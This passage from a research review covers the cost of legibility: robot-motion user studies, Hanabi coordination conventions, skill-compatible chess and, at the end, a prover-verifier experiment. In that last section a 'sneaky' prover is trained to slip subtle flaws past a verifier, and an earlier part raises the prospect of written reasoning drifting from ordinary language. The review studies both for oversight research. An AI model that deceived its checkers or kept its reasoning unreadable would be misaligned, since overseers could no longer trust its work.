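In their follow-up, the researchers therefore showed people only the first half of the movement, then asked them to guess the robot's goal. Confidence fell between a ceiling on exaggeration of 40 and one of 320. The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for this drop, presumably a misprint for 0.045, since the test statistic was 2.43. There was a much clearer rise in the belief that the robot was heading for neither goal. Extreme exaggeration therefore doesn't help viewers and probably does some harm, though the evidence for harm is weaker.

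No single upper limit will suit every scene. Cups that stand close together call for a wider swing than cups that stand well apart, so a legible planner already gives up less when the goal is less ambiguous. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a swing to either side points at a neighbour. Obstacles add a drawback that path length doesn't measure. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that was the clearest way to rule out the other goal.

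### Making tea with a robot

Working next to a robot is harder than watching one on video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with the robot HERB. HERB reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each person did the task with three kinds of robot motion, in varying order.

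Predictable motion minimised the cost function, and legible motion maximised the legibility score. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. A standard planner generated it by trying random arm positions until it found a clear route. The researchers chose the least legible of a small set of such routes, so it shows roughly the worst case for purely functional motion, not the typical case.

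Each round had four orders. The third was the main test because two cups stood close together and far from the robot. On that order, people identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible motion was no better than predictable motion. The benefit also depends on not already knowing the goal. One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order every round, and after that he identified them almost at once even with functional motion.

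Much of the gain disappeared before the order was finished. Fifteen people were faster with legible motion when timed until the last ingredient touched the tray, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In the recordings, some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure. On both measures, people were significantly slower with functional motion, which was erratic, than with predictable motion, which was efficient. Making erratic motion efficient therefore helped a good deal more than making efficient motion legible.

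When asked at the end which program was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred, people favoured legible motion over predictable motion, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall. Ratings of trust, safety and fluency did not differ significantly between the two.

The participants also rationalised what they had seen. They tended to rate the legible motion as both more legible and more predictable, although Dragan and colleagues had expected them to find the efficient motion more predictable. The two ratings were closely correlated (r = 0.91). Some people described the legible motion as "direct" or "efficient", and some wrongly remembered the efficient motion as heading for the wrong cup at first. To check whether the task had caused this, the researchers showed videos to 16 other people who did not have to infer a goal. About 70% of the time, these people chose the efficient motion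 as the closer match to their expectations.

So people who need to know a robot's goal seem to remember whichever motion helped them as the natural one. This eases the worry that exaggerated motion will look strange, but it is a problem for evaluations that rely on ratings, because people's descriptions of a movement may reflect how useful it was and reveal little about its shape. Participants also read intentions into the functional motion, which was random. One said the robot "tricked me", and another thought it was searching before it chose a cup.

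Part of the benefit probably comes from getting any kind of information early, whether or not the robot takes a detour to provide it. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025), people took a small peg from a robot arm in virtual reality, and they did better when they could see earlier at what angle they would have to pick it up. A robot that turns an object to its final angle at the start of a handover might help just as much without travelling any further.

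### The price in shared control

The researchers in the tea study gave all three kinds of motion the same duration, so they could not measure how much time legibility adds. The clearest recent evidence of legibility's drawbacks comes from *Legible Shared Autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot arm with a game controller while the robot guesses the target and helps. If the help is ambiguous, the user can't tell whether the robot has guessed right, so the user has to keep steering.

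The system doesn't plan a whole path in advance, since it can't know what the user will do. Thirty times a second, it chooses the action that maximises task value plus a weight times legibility. The legibility of an action is

log P(action | guessed goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

Each probability is the chance that a user who wanted that goal would make the same movement. The score is zero when the movement fits both goals equally well and negative when it fits the wrong goal better.

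Fifteen people used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Each made five reaches with a legibility weight of 0 and five with a weight of 1.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time | 9.91 s | 11.13 s | +12% |
| User's control effort | 19.96 | 14.50 | −27% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 5.08 | 8.25 | +62% |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 5.28 | 8.17 | +55% |

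The extra time is small but very consistent, and the test statistic implies that no participant was faster on average with the legible arm. The saving in effort is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers define control effort as the average size of the user's input at each moment, and the legible reaches lasted longer. Multiplying average effort by average time suggests that total input per reach fell by about 18%.

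The researchers argue that people with motor impairments would gladly give up a second for less work. That seems plausible, though they do not report that any participants had such an impairment. Legibility reduced effort and improved understanding here, but it made the pair slower. Someone who wants to eat dinner without tiring may accept an extra 1.2 seconds per reach, but a warehouse manager may not.

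A separate simulation tested the effect of the weight. In it, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets at weights of 0, 5 and 10. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. People were right 54% of the time at a weight of 0, which is close to chance, 96% at 5 and 99% at 10. The reduction in control effort also levelled off between 5 and 10. Intuitiveness ratings kept rising, from 3.90 to 6.70 and then 8.35, but collaboration ratings rose from 4.25 to 7.00 and then barely changed, at 6.95. Some people found the robot too assertive at the highest weight.

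The simulation study reports no task times, so we don't know how much longer tasks take at the higher weights. We can't work it out from the arm study either, because it measured distances on a different scale. Together, the two studies suggest that a moderate weight is sensible, but they don't give the trade-off curve a designer would need to choose a specific weight.

### Passing in a hallway

When a robot reaches for a cup, its goal matters to the person next to it, but someone meeting a robot in a hallway hardly cares about its destination and wants to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested what a robot should signal in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. They had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other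 way.

The robot used five methods in turn. One signalled the robot's destination, another gave no signal, and a third signalled a passing side chosen at random before the encounter. The other two adapted to the walker. One picked the side the walker seemed less likely to take, and the other, called social momentum, reinforced whichever side was already emerging from how the robot and walker were moving around each other.

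The second column below shows how long before the closest approach the encounter was settled, meaning that the two would pass at least 0.8 metres apart if both kept their current speed and direction. The third shows the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision.

| What the robot signalled | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence rating, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
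| Side, by social momentum | 1.63 s | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Side, adapted to the walker | 1.16 s | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Side, chosen at random | 1.22 s | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 0.14 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 0.09 | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination worked about as well as no signal, and the robot did even less of the avoiding. Both ends of the hallway lie on the same line, so the robot shows most clearly which end it is heading for by driving straight at it. That is also the most efficient path, but it doesn't show the walker which side the robot will pass on. A robot can therefore score perfectly on a legibility measure without giving its observer the information they need.

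People also made fewer abrupt changes of speed with all three methods that signalled a side than they did without a signal. But it isn't clear that they read the signal, because a robot that moves aside early widens the expected gap even if the walker notices nothing. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, the answers did not differ significantly between methods. The researchers added the analysis that produced the settling times and shares of avoidance after seeing those answers.

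The random method helps separate the effect of signalling from the effect of following convention. Most encounters ended with the robot and walker passing on the same conventional side. The random method went against that convention most often, yet it still settled encounters about a second earlier than no signal did. Committing early to a side seems to help even when it is the less usual side. For the adaptive methods, the researchers concede that they can't separate the effect of being clear from the effect of getting out of the way. This matters for the view because a robot could give way without signalling.

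### When the observer is distracted

A legible path has no benefit if nobody sees it. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing all the costs in the observer's model by a number that grows as attention falls. In the cup example, doubling that number lowers the probability the observer assigns to the right cup from 71% to 61% for the reach that veers to 20 cm. As the number grows without limit, that probability approaches 50% whatever the robot does, but the legible path is still 5 cm longer.

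In their second study, another 45 people listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked the same hallway. Encounters were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach when the robot used social momentum, 1.78 seconds before when it used the adapted side and 0.81 seconds before when it gave no signal, so signalling still helped when people were distracted. The walkers also changed speed less with social momentum than with no signal. But their ratings no longer differed significantly between methods, and the researchers found no support for their prediction that signalling would help distracted people more than attentive ones.

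One explanation is that people pick up motion from the corner of their eye without thinking about it. Another is that the robot was doing more of the avoiding, which helps a walker whether or not they look up. Its share of the avoiding was 0.24 and 0.23 with the two signals and 0.20 without one. These people were still glancing up from their phones, so the study is weak evidence about empty rooms. In an empty room, legible motion can only add time, so a robot that can detect people should set its legibility weight to zero when no one is there.

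### Clutter and mistakes

Most tests of legible motion use two or three well-spaced objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robot arms reach for one of 5 objects in a row or one of 20 crowded together. The arms stopped partway, and people ranked their guesses about the target. Guesses were significantly further from the right object on the crowded table with both legible planners tested.

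Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues designed a planner for cluttered tables that treats the target as attracting the robot's hand and every other object as repelling it. It beat an established legible planner on the crowded table but not on the tidy one, so results from tidy tables may not carry over to crowded ones. This fits the case of a goal that sits between two others, since on a crowded table a hand that swings away from one object usually moves towards another.

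However, neither planner was designed purely for efficiency, so the experiment didn't test whether legible motion beats a straight reach in clutter. Many participants asked for straighter and smoother movements. More objects also make guessing harder however the arm moves, and the study doesn't separate that effect from the loss of legibility.

A person may also need to read a robot's motion to know when to stop it. If an arm is about to put a part in the wrong place, legible motion should reveal the mistake early. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people watched an arm place coloured shapes in holes and pushed it back on course when they thought it was going wrong. The arm's target was the correct hole in either 25% or 75% of trials. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading,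 and the misleading paths first headed for holes other than the target.

The type of motion had no significant effect on how well people judged when to step in. The robot's reliability mattered more, with people failing to correct 11% of the unreliable robot's errors but only 3% of the reliable one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a reliable robot to a higher standard and give an unreliable one the benefit of the doubt.

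The study had only ten people for each combination of motion and reliability, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Half of the errors also ended on the bare workbench near the right hole, and motion that distinguishes one hole from another may not help much with those. Still, one would expect legible motion to be especially valuable for supervision, and the best available test found no benefit.

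*Legible Shared Autonomy* raises a related danger. When its robot is confident and close to the target, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20%. If the robot is confident but wrong, its legible motion shows the mistake sooner, but the user may have only 20% of the control to correct it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test this case.

### Who pays and who gains

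Whether a pair finishes sooner depends on which of them finishes last. Suppose the robot takes R seconds, and the person needs c seconds to identify the goal and then h seconds to do their own part. The job is done after

max(R, c + h)

seconds. Say that R is 8, c is 4 and h is 6, so the job takes 10 seconds. If legible motion adds one second to the robot's time and takes 1.5 seconds off the time to identify the goal, the job takes 9 seconds, and the pair gains a second. If the person's own part takes only 3 seconds, the robot finishes last in both cases. The job then goes from 8 seconds to 9, although the person still identified the goal sooner.

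The tea study resembles the second case. Dragan and colleagues note that the robot took longer than the participants to do its part, so a person who started sooner mostly waited longer at the end. The 33% improvement in identifying the cup would therefore not have got the tea served any faster. Legible motion is more likely to save time where the person takes longer than the robot, or where a wrong guess means starting again.

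The benefit also depends on how often someone needs the signal. If a legible reach takes the robot one second longer but saves the pair three seconds whenever somebody is waiting on an ambiguous goal, it saves time overall only if that happens on more than a third of reaches. Researchers design experiments so that it happens on nearly every reach they analyse, because that is the situation they want to study. A kitchen or warehouse would presumably have many reaches that nobody needs to interpret.

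The person who benefits from legible behaviour is often not the one who bears its drawbacks. In the hallway, the walker has a smoother trip, while the robot's owner bears the burden of any detour. Under shared control, the user gives up some time but saves effort, so the same person can judge whether the exchange is worth it. Legible behaviour is easier to defend when the person who bears its drawbacks also benefits.

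Among these user studies, only *Legible Shared Autonomy* reports how much extra time legible motion took. The tea study held the robot's duration fixed. The hallway studies report people's movements and the robot's share of avoidance, but not how much longer the robot's trips became. The clutter study measured only people's guesses. There is fairly good evidence that legible motion helps people who have to respond to it when there are few possible goals and the robot signals the one that matters. But the evidence that this help outweighs the extra time rests on one study of 15 people, in which the pair was slower. A better test would let the robot take as long as its path requires and time both partners until the job is done.

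## The view that the best-scoring behaviour is often unreadable to people

A robot arm can fetch a cup without showing people which cup it is reaching for, and its designers can then make the goal clear by having the arm swing wider. Designers can't add a separate signal in some cooperative games, because the players can communicate only through their moves. Two programs that train together for millions of games can develop private meanings for those moves, which help them score very well but are impossible for an outsider to guess. On this view, the same is likely wherever a system trains only for score with a partner that can learn its signals. The best evidence comes from the card game Hanabi.

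### Hints in Hanabi

Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and each stack must run from 1 to 5 in order. Each correctly played card earns a point, so the maximum is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards and can see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand, as in "your first and third cards are red". The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. The game ends after three wrongly played cards, and under the published rules the team then scores zero. Some researchers let the team keep its points instead, which makes scores from different studies harder to compare.

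Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team is trying to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a number, so the hints can't spell everything out. Players therefore also consider why a partner chose a particular hint. Suppose Bob points out the one red card in Ann's hand. Knowing that the card is red doesn't make it safe to play, but Bob would have had little reason to give that hint if it weren't, so Ann takes his choice as a message to play the card, and she does.

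A convention gives an action an agreed meaning beyond its literal content. Beginners tend to arrive at the convention "play the card I point to" in their first game. Experienced players use much stranger ones, including a hint that deliberately misleads one player so that another will see the mistake coming, work out which card must be in their own hand, and play it in time.

### One hint for four players

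The strongest case for this view is a strategy that *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox et al., 2015) adapts from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or blue hat. They can see every hat but their own, and they take turns guessing their own colour aloud. The first person says "blue" if the other four are wearing an odd number of blue hats, and "red" otherwise. Each of those four can then work out their own colour by counting the blue hats on the other three, so four of the five guesses are certain to be right.

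In the five-player Hanabi version, each hand takes the place of a hat. Everyone follows the same rules for choosing the best move for any hand they can see, and each move has a code. Codes 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and codes 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. The player giving the hint adds up the codes of the other four hands and announces the remainder after dividing by 8:

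hint = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) mod 8

The player can announce a number from 0 to 7 because there are eight kinds of hint. A hint can go to any of four players, and it can name either a number or a colour. Suppose the codes are 3, 5, 1 and 6. They sum to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so the player gives the hint that stands for 7 on the agreed list, a colour hint to the fourth player. Each of the other players then finds their own code by subtracting the codes they can see from 7 and adding 8 until the result is no longer negative.

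| Player | Codes they see | Sum | Own code | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 1, 6 | 12 | 3 | Play fourth card |
| Second | 3, 1, 6 | 10 | 5 | Discard second card |
| Third | 3, 5, 6 | 14 | 1 | Play second card |
| Fourth | 3, 5, 1 | 9 | 6 | Discard third card |

One token carries separate instructions for four people. A choice among eight hints conveys three bits of information, and each person gets a different three bits because each already knows a different part of the sum.

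Someone who takes the hint literally hears only that the fourth player has, say, two blue cards. This is true but useless, because the hint-giver chose that player and a colour only to encode a 7, and any colour in the hand would have worked. If the fourth player then plays a blue card, as people usually would, the team may well lose a life. The other three players learn nothing about their own hands.

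This strategy averaged 23.00 points over a million simulated games. A more elaborate version, in which hints narrow down what a card is instead of recommending a move, averaged 24.68. That is only 0.19 points below the 24.87 averaged by players whom Cox and colleagues simulated as cheating by looking at their own cards.

Bard and colleagues tested WTFWThat, a program that uses such a code, and FireFlower, whose programmer gave it conventions like those people use.

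| Players | FireFlower (human-style) | WTFWThat (hat code) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.56 | 19.45 |
| 3 | 21.05 | 24.20 |
| 4 | 21.78 | 24.83 |

With three or four players, the human-style program is about 3 points behind. With two it is 3 points ahead, presumably because a hint then has only one listener and there are no messages to combine. FireFlower's programmer aimed for perfect games rather than a high average, which may explain some of the gap. But that can't explain much of the four-player gap, because FireFlower had perfect scores in 26.5% of those games and WTFWThat in 87.2%. A code that people can't read at sight does seem to score clearly higher when a hint has several listeners.

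### Conventions that only one pair knows

Anyone can look up the hat code, but learned agents develop their codes by trial and error, and nobody writes them down. An agent's self-play score is its average score with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is its average score with a partner that trained separately.

Bard and colleagues trained learned agents called ACHA for 20 billion turns, and the best scored 22.73 in two-player self-play. They then paired up ten ACHA agents from separate training runs. According to *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post by one of the researchers, the new teams averaged 2 or 3 points, less than the 5.1 that a simple program gets by giving hints at random. The agents had learned incompatible conventions. One used colour hints to tell its partner that it could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play.

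Neither convention is obviously better, and training from a different random start could have produced either. So the collapse in cross-play scores doesn't show that high scores require unreadable play. The agents may have been unreadable only because nothing in their training discouraged it.

### What it costs to remove them

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and always score 1. Agents that train apart also settle on one of the nine, but they match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Two strangers who both notice that the 0.9 lever is the only distinctive one can choose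 it and score 0.9 every time, which is 0.1 less than agents that trained together.

Their method, other-play, trains an agent to do well with partners that may have labelled things differently:

maximise the average, over relabellings φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the names of the five colours. If an agent uses a red hint to mean "play your first card", its partner may see that hint as green, and the convention fails. φ doesn't change number hints, because the order of the numbers matters to the game.

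Adding other-play to a strong self-play method called SAD changed the self-play score from 23.97 to 23.93 and raised cross-play from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding it to a version of SAD that also had to predict which cards are playable changed self-play from 24.09 to 24.06 and raised cross-play from 17.65 to 22.07. The self-play losses of 0.04 and 0.03 points are about the size of the measurement error, so the agents lost almost nothing by dropping conventions that had kept unfamiliar partners from understanding them.

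Shuffling the colours doesn't remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, deal with this by changing what the agent believes about earlier moves. At each turn, the agent chooses as if all past moves had been random but all future moves will be sensible. A random hint carries only its literal content, so a card that someone calls green is green and there is nothing more to infer. Formally, the agent values a situation at

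V(τᵢ) = average of V₁(τ), with τ drawn from B₀(τᵢ)

where τᵢ is what player i has seen, τ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and V₁ is the expected score if everyone plays the new strategy from now on. B₀ gives the probability of each full history on the assumption that the old strategy, here random play, produced the earlier moves. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of facts. The researchers prove that the same starting strategy always leads to the same new one, so separate training runs should agree.

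The researchers illustrate this tradeoff with a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play use the light, but some settle on "on" for dog and others on "on" for cat. When the researchers mixed these agents, the pairs scored +10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and score 5 with any partner trained the same way. Their hint is readable because Bob sees the pet itself, but they give up half the available points to provide it.

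An agent can also repeat the procedure, assuming at level 2 that past moves came from a level 1 player, at level 3 from a level 2 player, and so on. This brings conventions back, but only ones that follow step by step from literal play. The last column below gives scores for play with a network trained on an online gaming site's records to imitate people.

| Agent (two players) | With its own copy | With a separately trained copy | With the imitation of people |
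|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agent scores about 3 points lower in self-play because it uses no conventions. The level 4 agent regains nearly all of those points and can still play with a separately trained agent of the same kind. The highest self-play score among learned agents at the time was 24.61, half a point above the level 4 agent, and came from a method that also searches through possible continuations during the game.

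Literal play isn't the most readable kind for people, either. The level 4 agent does better than the level 1 agent when paired with the agent that imitates people, probably because people read more into a hint than it literally states and expect their partners to do the same.

The main reply to this view is that the loss from being legible depends on the partner, as these scores show. With other-play as the baseline, the level 1 agent, which is the legible system here, scores 3.2 points lower when each agent plays with its own copies (20.92 against 24.14). It scores 5 points higher when each plays with the imitation of people (13.56 against 8.55). Self-play scores are also a poor guide to which agent a person should choose, since other-play and level 4 score about the same in the first column but are 8 points apart in the last.

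### Playing with people

Far fewer researchers have tested agents with live partners than with programs that imitate people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which scores 23.99 when paired with a copy of itself. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The study let teams keep their points when that happened, so both averages would be lower under the published rules. People scored higher with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

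Other researchers started from how people talk. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker is being relevant and informative, so "some of the guests have left" implies that others are still there. Ann relied on this kind of implied meaning, called conversational implicature, when she played her red card. For *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017) built an agent on such principles and tested it with 224 people. It averaged about 15.0 with people and 12.6 with a copy of itself, according to a survey of published scores in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021). On these figures, one of the weaker agents in self-play was a far better partner for people than one of the strongest, though the two studies differed in their players and procedures.

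Liang and colleagues (2019) compared an agent that gives hints with implied meanings against one that gives as much literal information as it can. The first agent averaged about 15 points with people and 18.9 in self-play. Bard and colleagues report that people were more likely to take this agent for a human, and Siu and colleagues add that this was the only significant difference in the survey answers. The result is therefore evidence that the hints seemed natural, but weaker evidence that people liked the agent better.

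Siu and colleagues then ran the study that best separates score from preference. They had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a rule-based program. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), and participants clearly preferred SmartBot, although the researchers had expected other-play to score higher and be more popular. Participants also trusted SmartBot more, felt they understood it better and considered it the better player. One complained of the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

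Three people scored 24 points in a game with other-play, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the questionnaire allowed. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players judged other-play much more harshly than novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. The researchers suggest that experts depend on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes harder.

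SmartBot was not designed for people. It interprets its partner's moves as if the partner followed SmartBot's own rules, and it can draw impossible conclusions about its cards when the partner doesn't. The study therefore doesn't show that designing for legibility is worthwhile, but it does show that a game score can miss most of what people dislike about a partner they can't read. The score matters little if people would refuse to work with that partner again. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires to measure how cooperative a partner seems, separately from the score. Part of its data comes from 94 people who each played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned one.

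Agents that learn from people can score well with them. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two such agents with human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. When they all played with a wide range of strangers, both agents outscored the experts. But the experts had a clear lead when they played with one another, which suggests that they too rely on conventions outsiders don't share.

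### A common test, and language models

Human studies are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for people. They trained networks to imitate players in more than 100,000 two-player games and 46,000 three-player games from an online site, then improved them by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the human style. Entrants to the challenge get 1,000 games with the stand-ins and may learn from a small public set of human games.

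| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained to partner an imitation of people | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Stand-ins with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

With two players, the off-belief agent comes within 2 points of the stand-ins' own score, although it was trained without human games. It scores much higher with these stand-ins than with the earlier imitation of people, perhaps because networks that only imitate tend to play badly in unfamiliar positions. Before the extra training, the two-player imitations lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games, even when playing with copies of themselves.

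The stand-ins represent keen players rather than people in general. All the games they learned from follow a written set of conventions called H-group, which a beginner would find hard to read. The public two-player games average 23.37 points, but *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for human pairs on the same site. No game in the public set scored below 13, and online players often abandon games that are going badly, so the higher figure probably overstates how well they usually play. The researchers haven't yet tested the stand-ins with live players.

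DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, had no training in Hanabi. With two players, its median score was zero even after the researchers described the H-group conventions to it, although the description nearly doubled its average. With three players, the description made little difference, and R1 still beat every other entrant. Each test covered only 100 games. R1 dates from January 2025, so current models may well do better.

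Other benchmarks have language models play Hanabi together. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) uses five-player games in which each model states what it infers about the other players' intentions as well as choosing a move. It scores these statements separately from the game, which could help distinguish a model that misread a hint from one that read it correctly and played badly. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models in games of two to five players, with three styles of prompt. Fine-tuning a small open model on Hanabi data raised its score to that of strong commercial reasoning models.

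Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so their hints may be closer to human habits than those of an agent trained only with copies of itself. Fine-tuning a model for score could make its hints harder for a person to follow, but neither benchmark was designed to test this. The same worry applies to written reasoning, which could drift away from ordinary language.

### Chess with a weaker partner

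Hanabi is unusual in how heavily it relies on hints. Chess can be used to check whether the strongest player can be a poor partner even when nobody needs to send a message. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong engines with Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case players at about the 20th percentile of an online site. In their tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult. The opposing team was another copy of Maia and Leela, an open-source engine of superhuman strength.

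One engine, the Expector, looks two moves ahead and averages over who might move and what that player would probably do. It won 66.5% of the available points in tag-team games but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another engine, Maia with a search procedure added, got less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess but still came out ahead in the team games. Weakness alone didn't help, since a team of two plain Maias lost.

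The researchers measured how much each move reduced its team's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Team | Strong partner's average loss per move | Maia's average loss per move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela and Maia | 1.16 | 4.21 |
| Expector and Maia | 1.37 | 3.37 |

The Expector gave up 0.21 points on each of its own moves, and its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner did. Hamade and colleagues call a move interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up well. Roytburg and colleagues apply a similar test to written reasoning, in which a weaker model has to finish what a stronger one began.

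But some of that 0.84 came from setting traps for the other team's Maia, which has nothing to do with being readable. Traps matter even more in a variant called hand and brain, where the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The engine that did best there, with 60%, led its partner to choose slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen alone, so it seems to have won by drawing mistakes from its opponents. Hamade and colleagues show convincingly that a weaker engine can be the better teammate, but their results don't establish that better teammates are always easier to follow.

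The benefit also depended on the partner's style. Engines trained to suit Maia lost when the researchers paired them with an equally strong, weakened version of the engine Stockfish instead. A general-purpose Expector did better with imitations of 23 individual human players, winning a median of 53.3%. No people took part, so it is unknown how well any of this would work with a live partner.

### Efficient codes and arbitrary ones

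The results in Hanabi have two causes, which most arguments for the view don't distinguish. Play can be unreadable because it is arbitrary. "Red means play your first card" works no better than "blue means play your first card", so a person can't guess which one a pair of agents settled on. Play can also be unreadable because it is efficient, as when a single hint encodes instructions for four people as a sum that none of them would think to calculate.

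Other-play removed many arbitrary conventions and lost at most 0.04 points in self-play. Level 4 off-belief agents match its self-play score with conventions that a stranger could in principle derive from the rules. For two-player Hanabi, the view is mostly wrong about the best scores, because agents that can cooperate with separately trained partners can earn nearly all of the points. However, their scores with imitations of people show that they aren't yet fully readable to us.

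Replacing a more efficient code loses more points, and the loss grows with the number of listeners. With three players, the level 4 off-belief agent scored 23.02 with separately trained partners, while the hat code scored 24.20 with copies of itself. That 1.2-point gap is smaller than the 3-point gap between the hat code and FireFlower, so part of FireFlower's deficit probably came from its particular rules rather than from readability. Nobody has published a comparable four-player score for off-belief agents, and the gap could be wider there.

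Even the hat code is partly arbitrary. The eight kinds of hint can stand for the numbers 0 to 7 in 40,320 different orders, all equally good, and players from teams that use different orders would fail if they played together. Publishing the order solves that problem. Cox and colleagues believe that people could use the simpler version of their strategy after a little practice. But in the version that scores 24.68, each player has to keep a table of possibilities for every card in every hand, so a person could know exactly how the code works and still be unable to read it in time.

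People may therefore be able to learn an agent's conventions even when they are unfamiliar. In the study by Siu and colleagues, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, so people were adapting to their partners within an hour or two. Neither Siu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues told participants anything about how the agents played. A page of instructions might close part of the gap, much as a description of human conventions helped DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games. Testing this would take little more than an existing agent and a few dozen players.

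## The view that a separate translator can carry the cost

A page of instructions might help people follow a Hanabi agent whose conventions they don't know, without changing how the agent plays. Language models allow a more general version, in which one model solves the problem in whatever way scores best and another rewrites the result for a reader. The solver isn't trained to be readable, so readability can't lower its score. On this view, much of the legibility tax arises because researchers use one model for both jobs. The idea goes back to the experiment that introduced the term "legibility tax".

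### Helpful and sneaky solutions

In Kirchner and colleagues' school-maths experiment at OpenAI, a small model called the verifier stands in for the human reader. It reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be right. A much larger model, the prover, writes the solutions. The researchers instruct it to be helpful half the time and otherwise to be sneaky by slipping in a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

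Training runs in rounds. The verifier first learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using pairs of solutions to the same problem. The prover then learns, through reinforcement learning, to write solutions that suit its role and score highly with the verifier. Sneaky solutions from each round are added to the verifier's training data for the next, so a trick that fooled the verifier once tends to stop working. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the data carry over.

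The game is meant to produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. No neural network will have either property perfectly, so the researchers looked for improvement from round to round.

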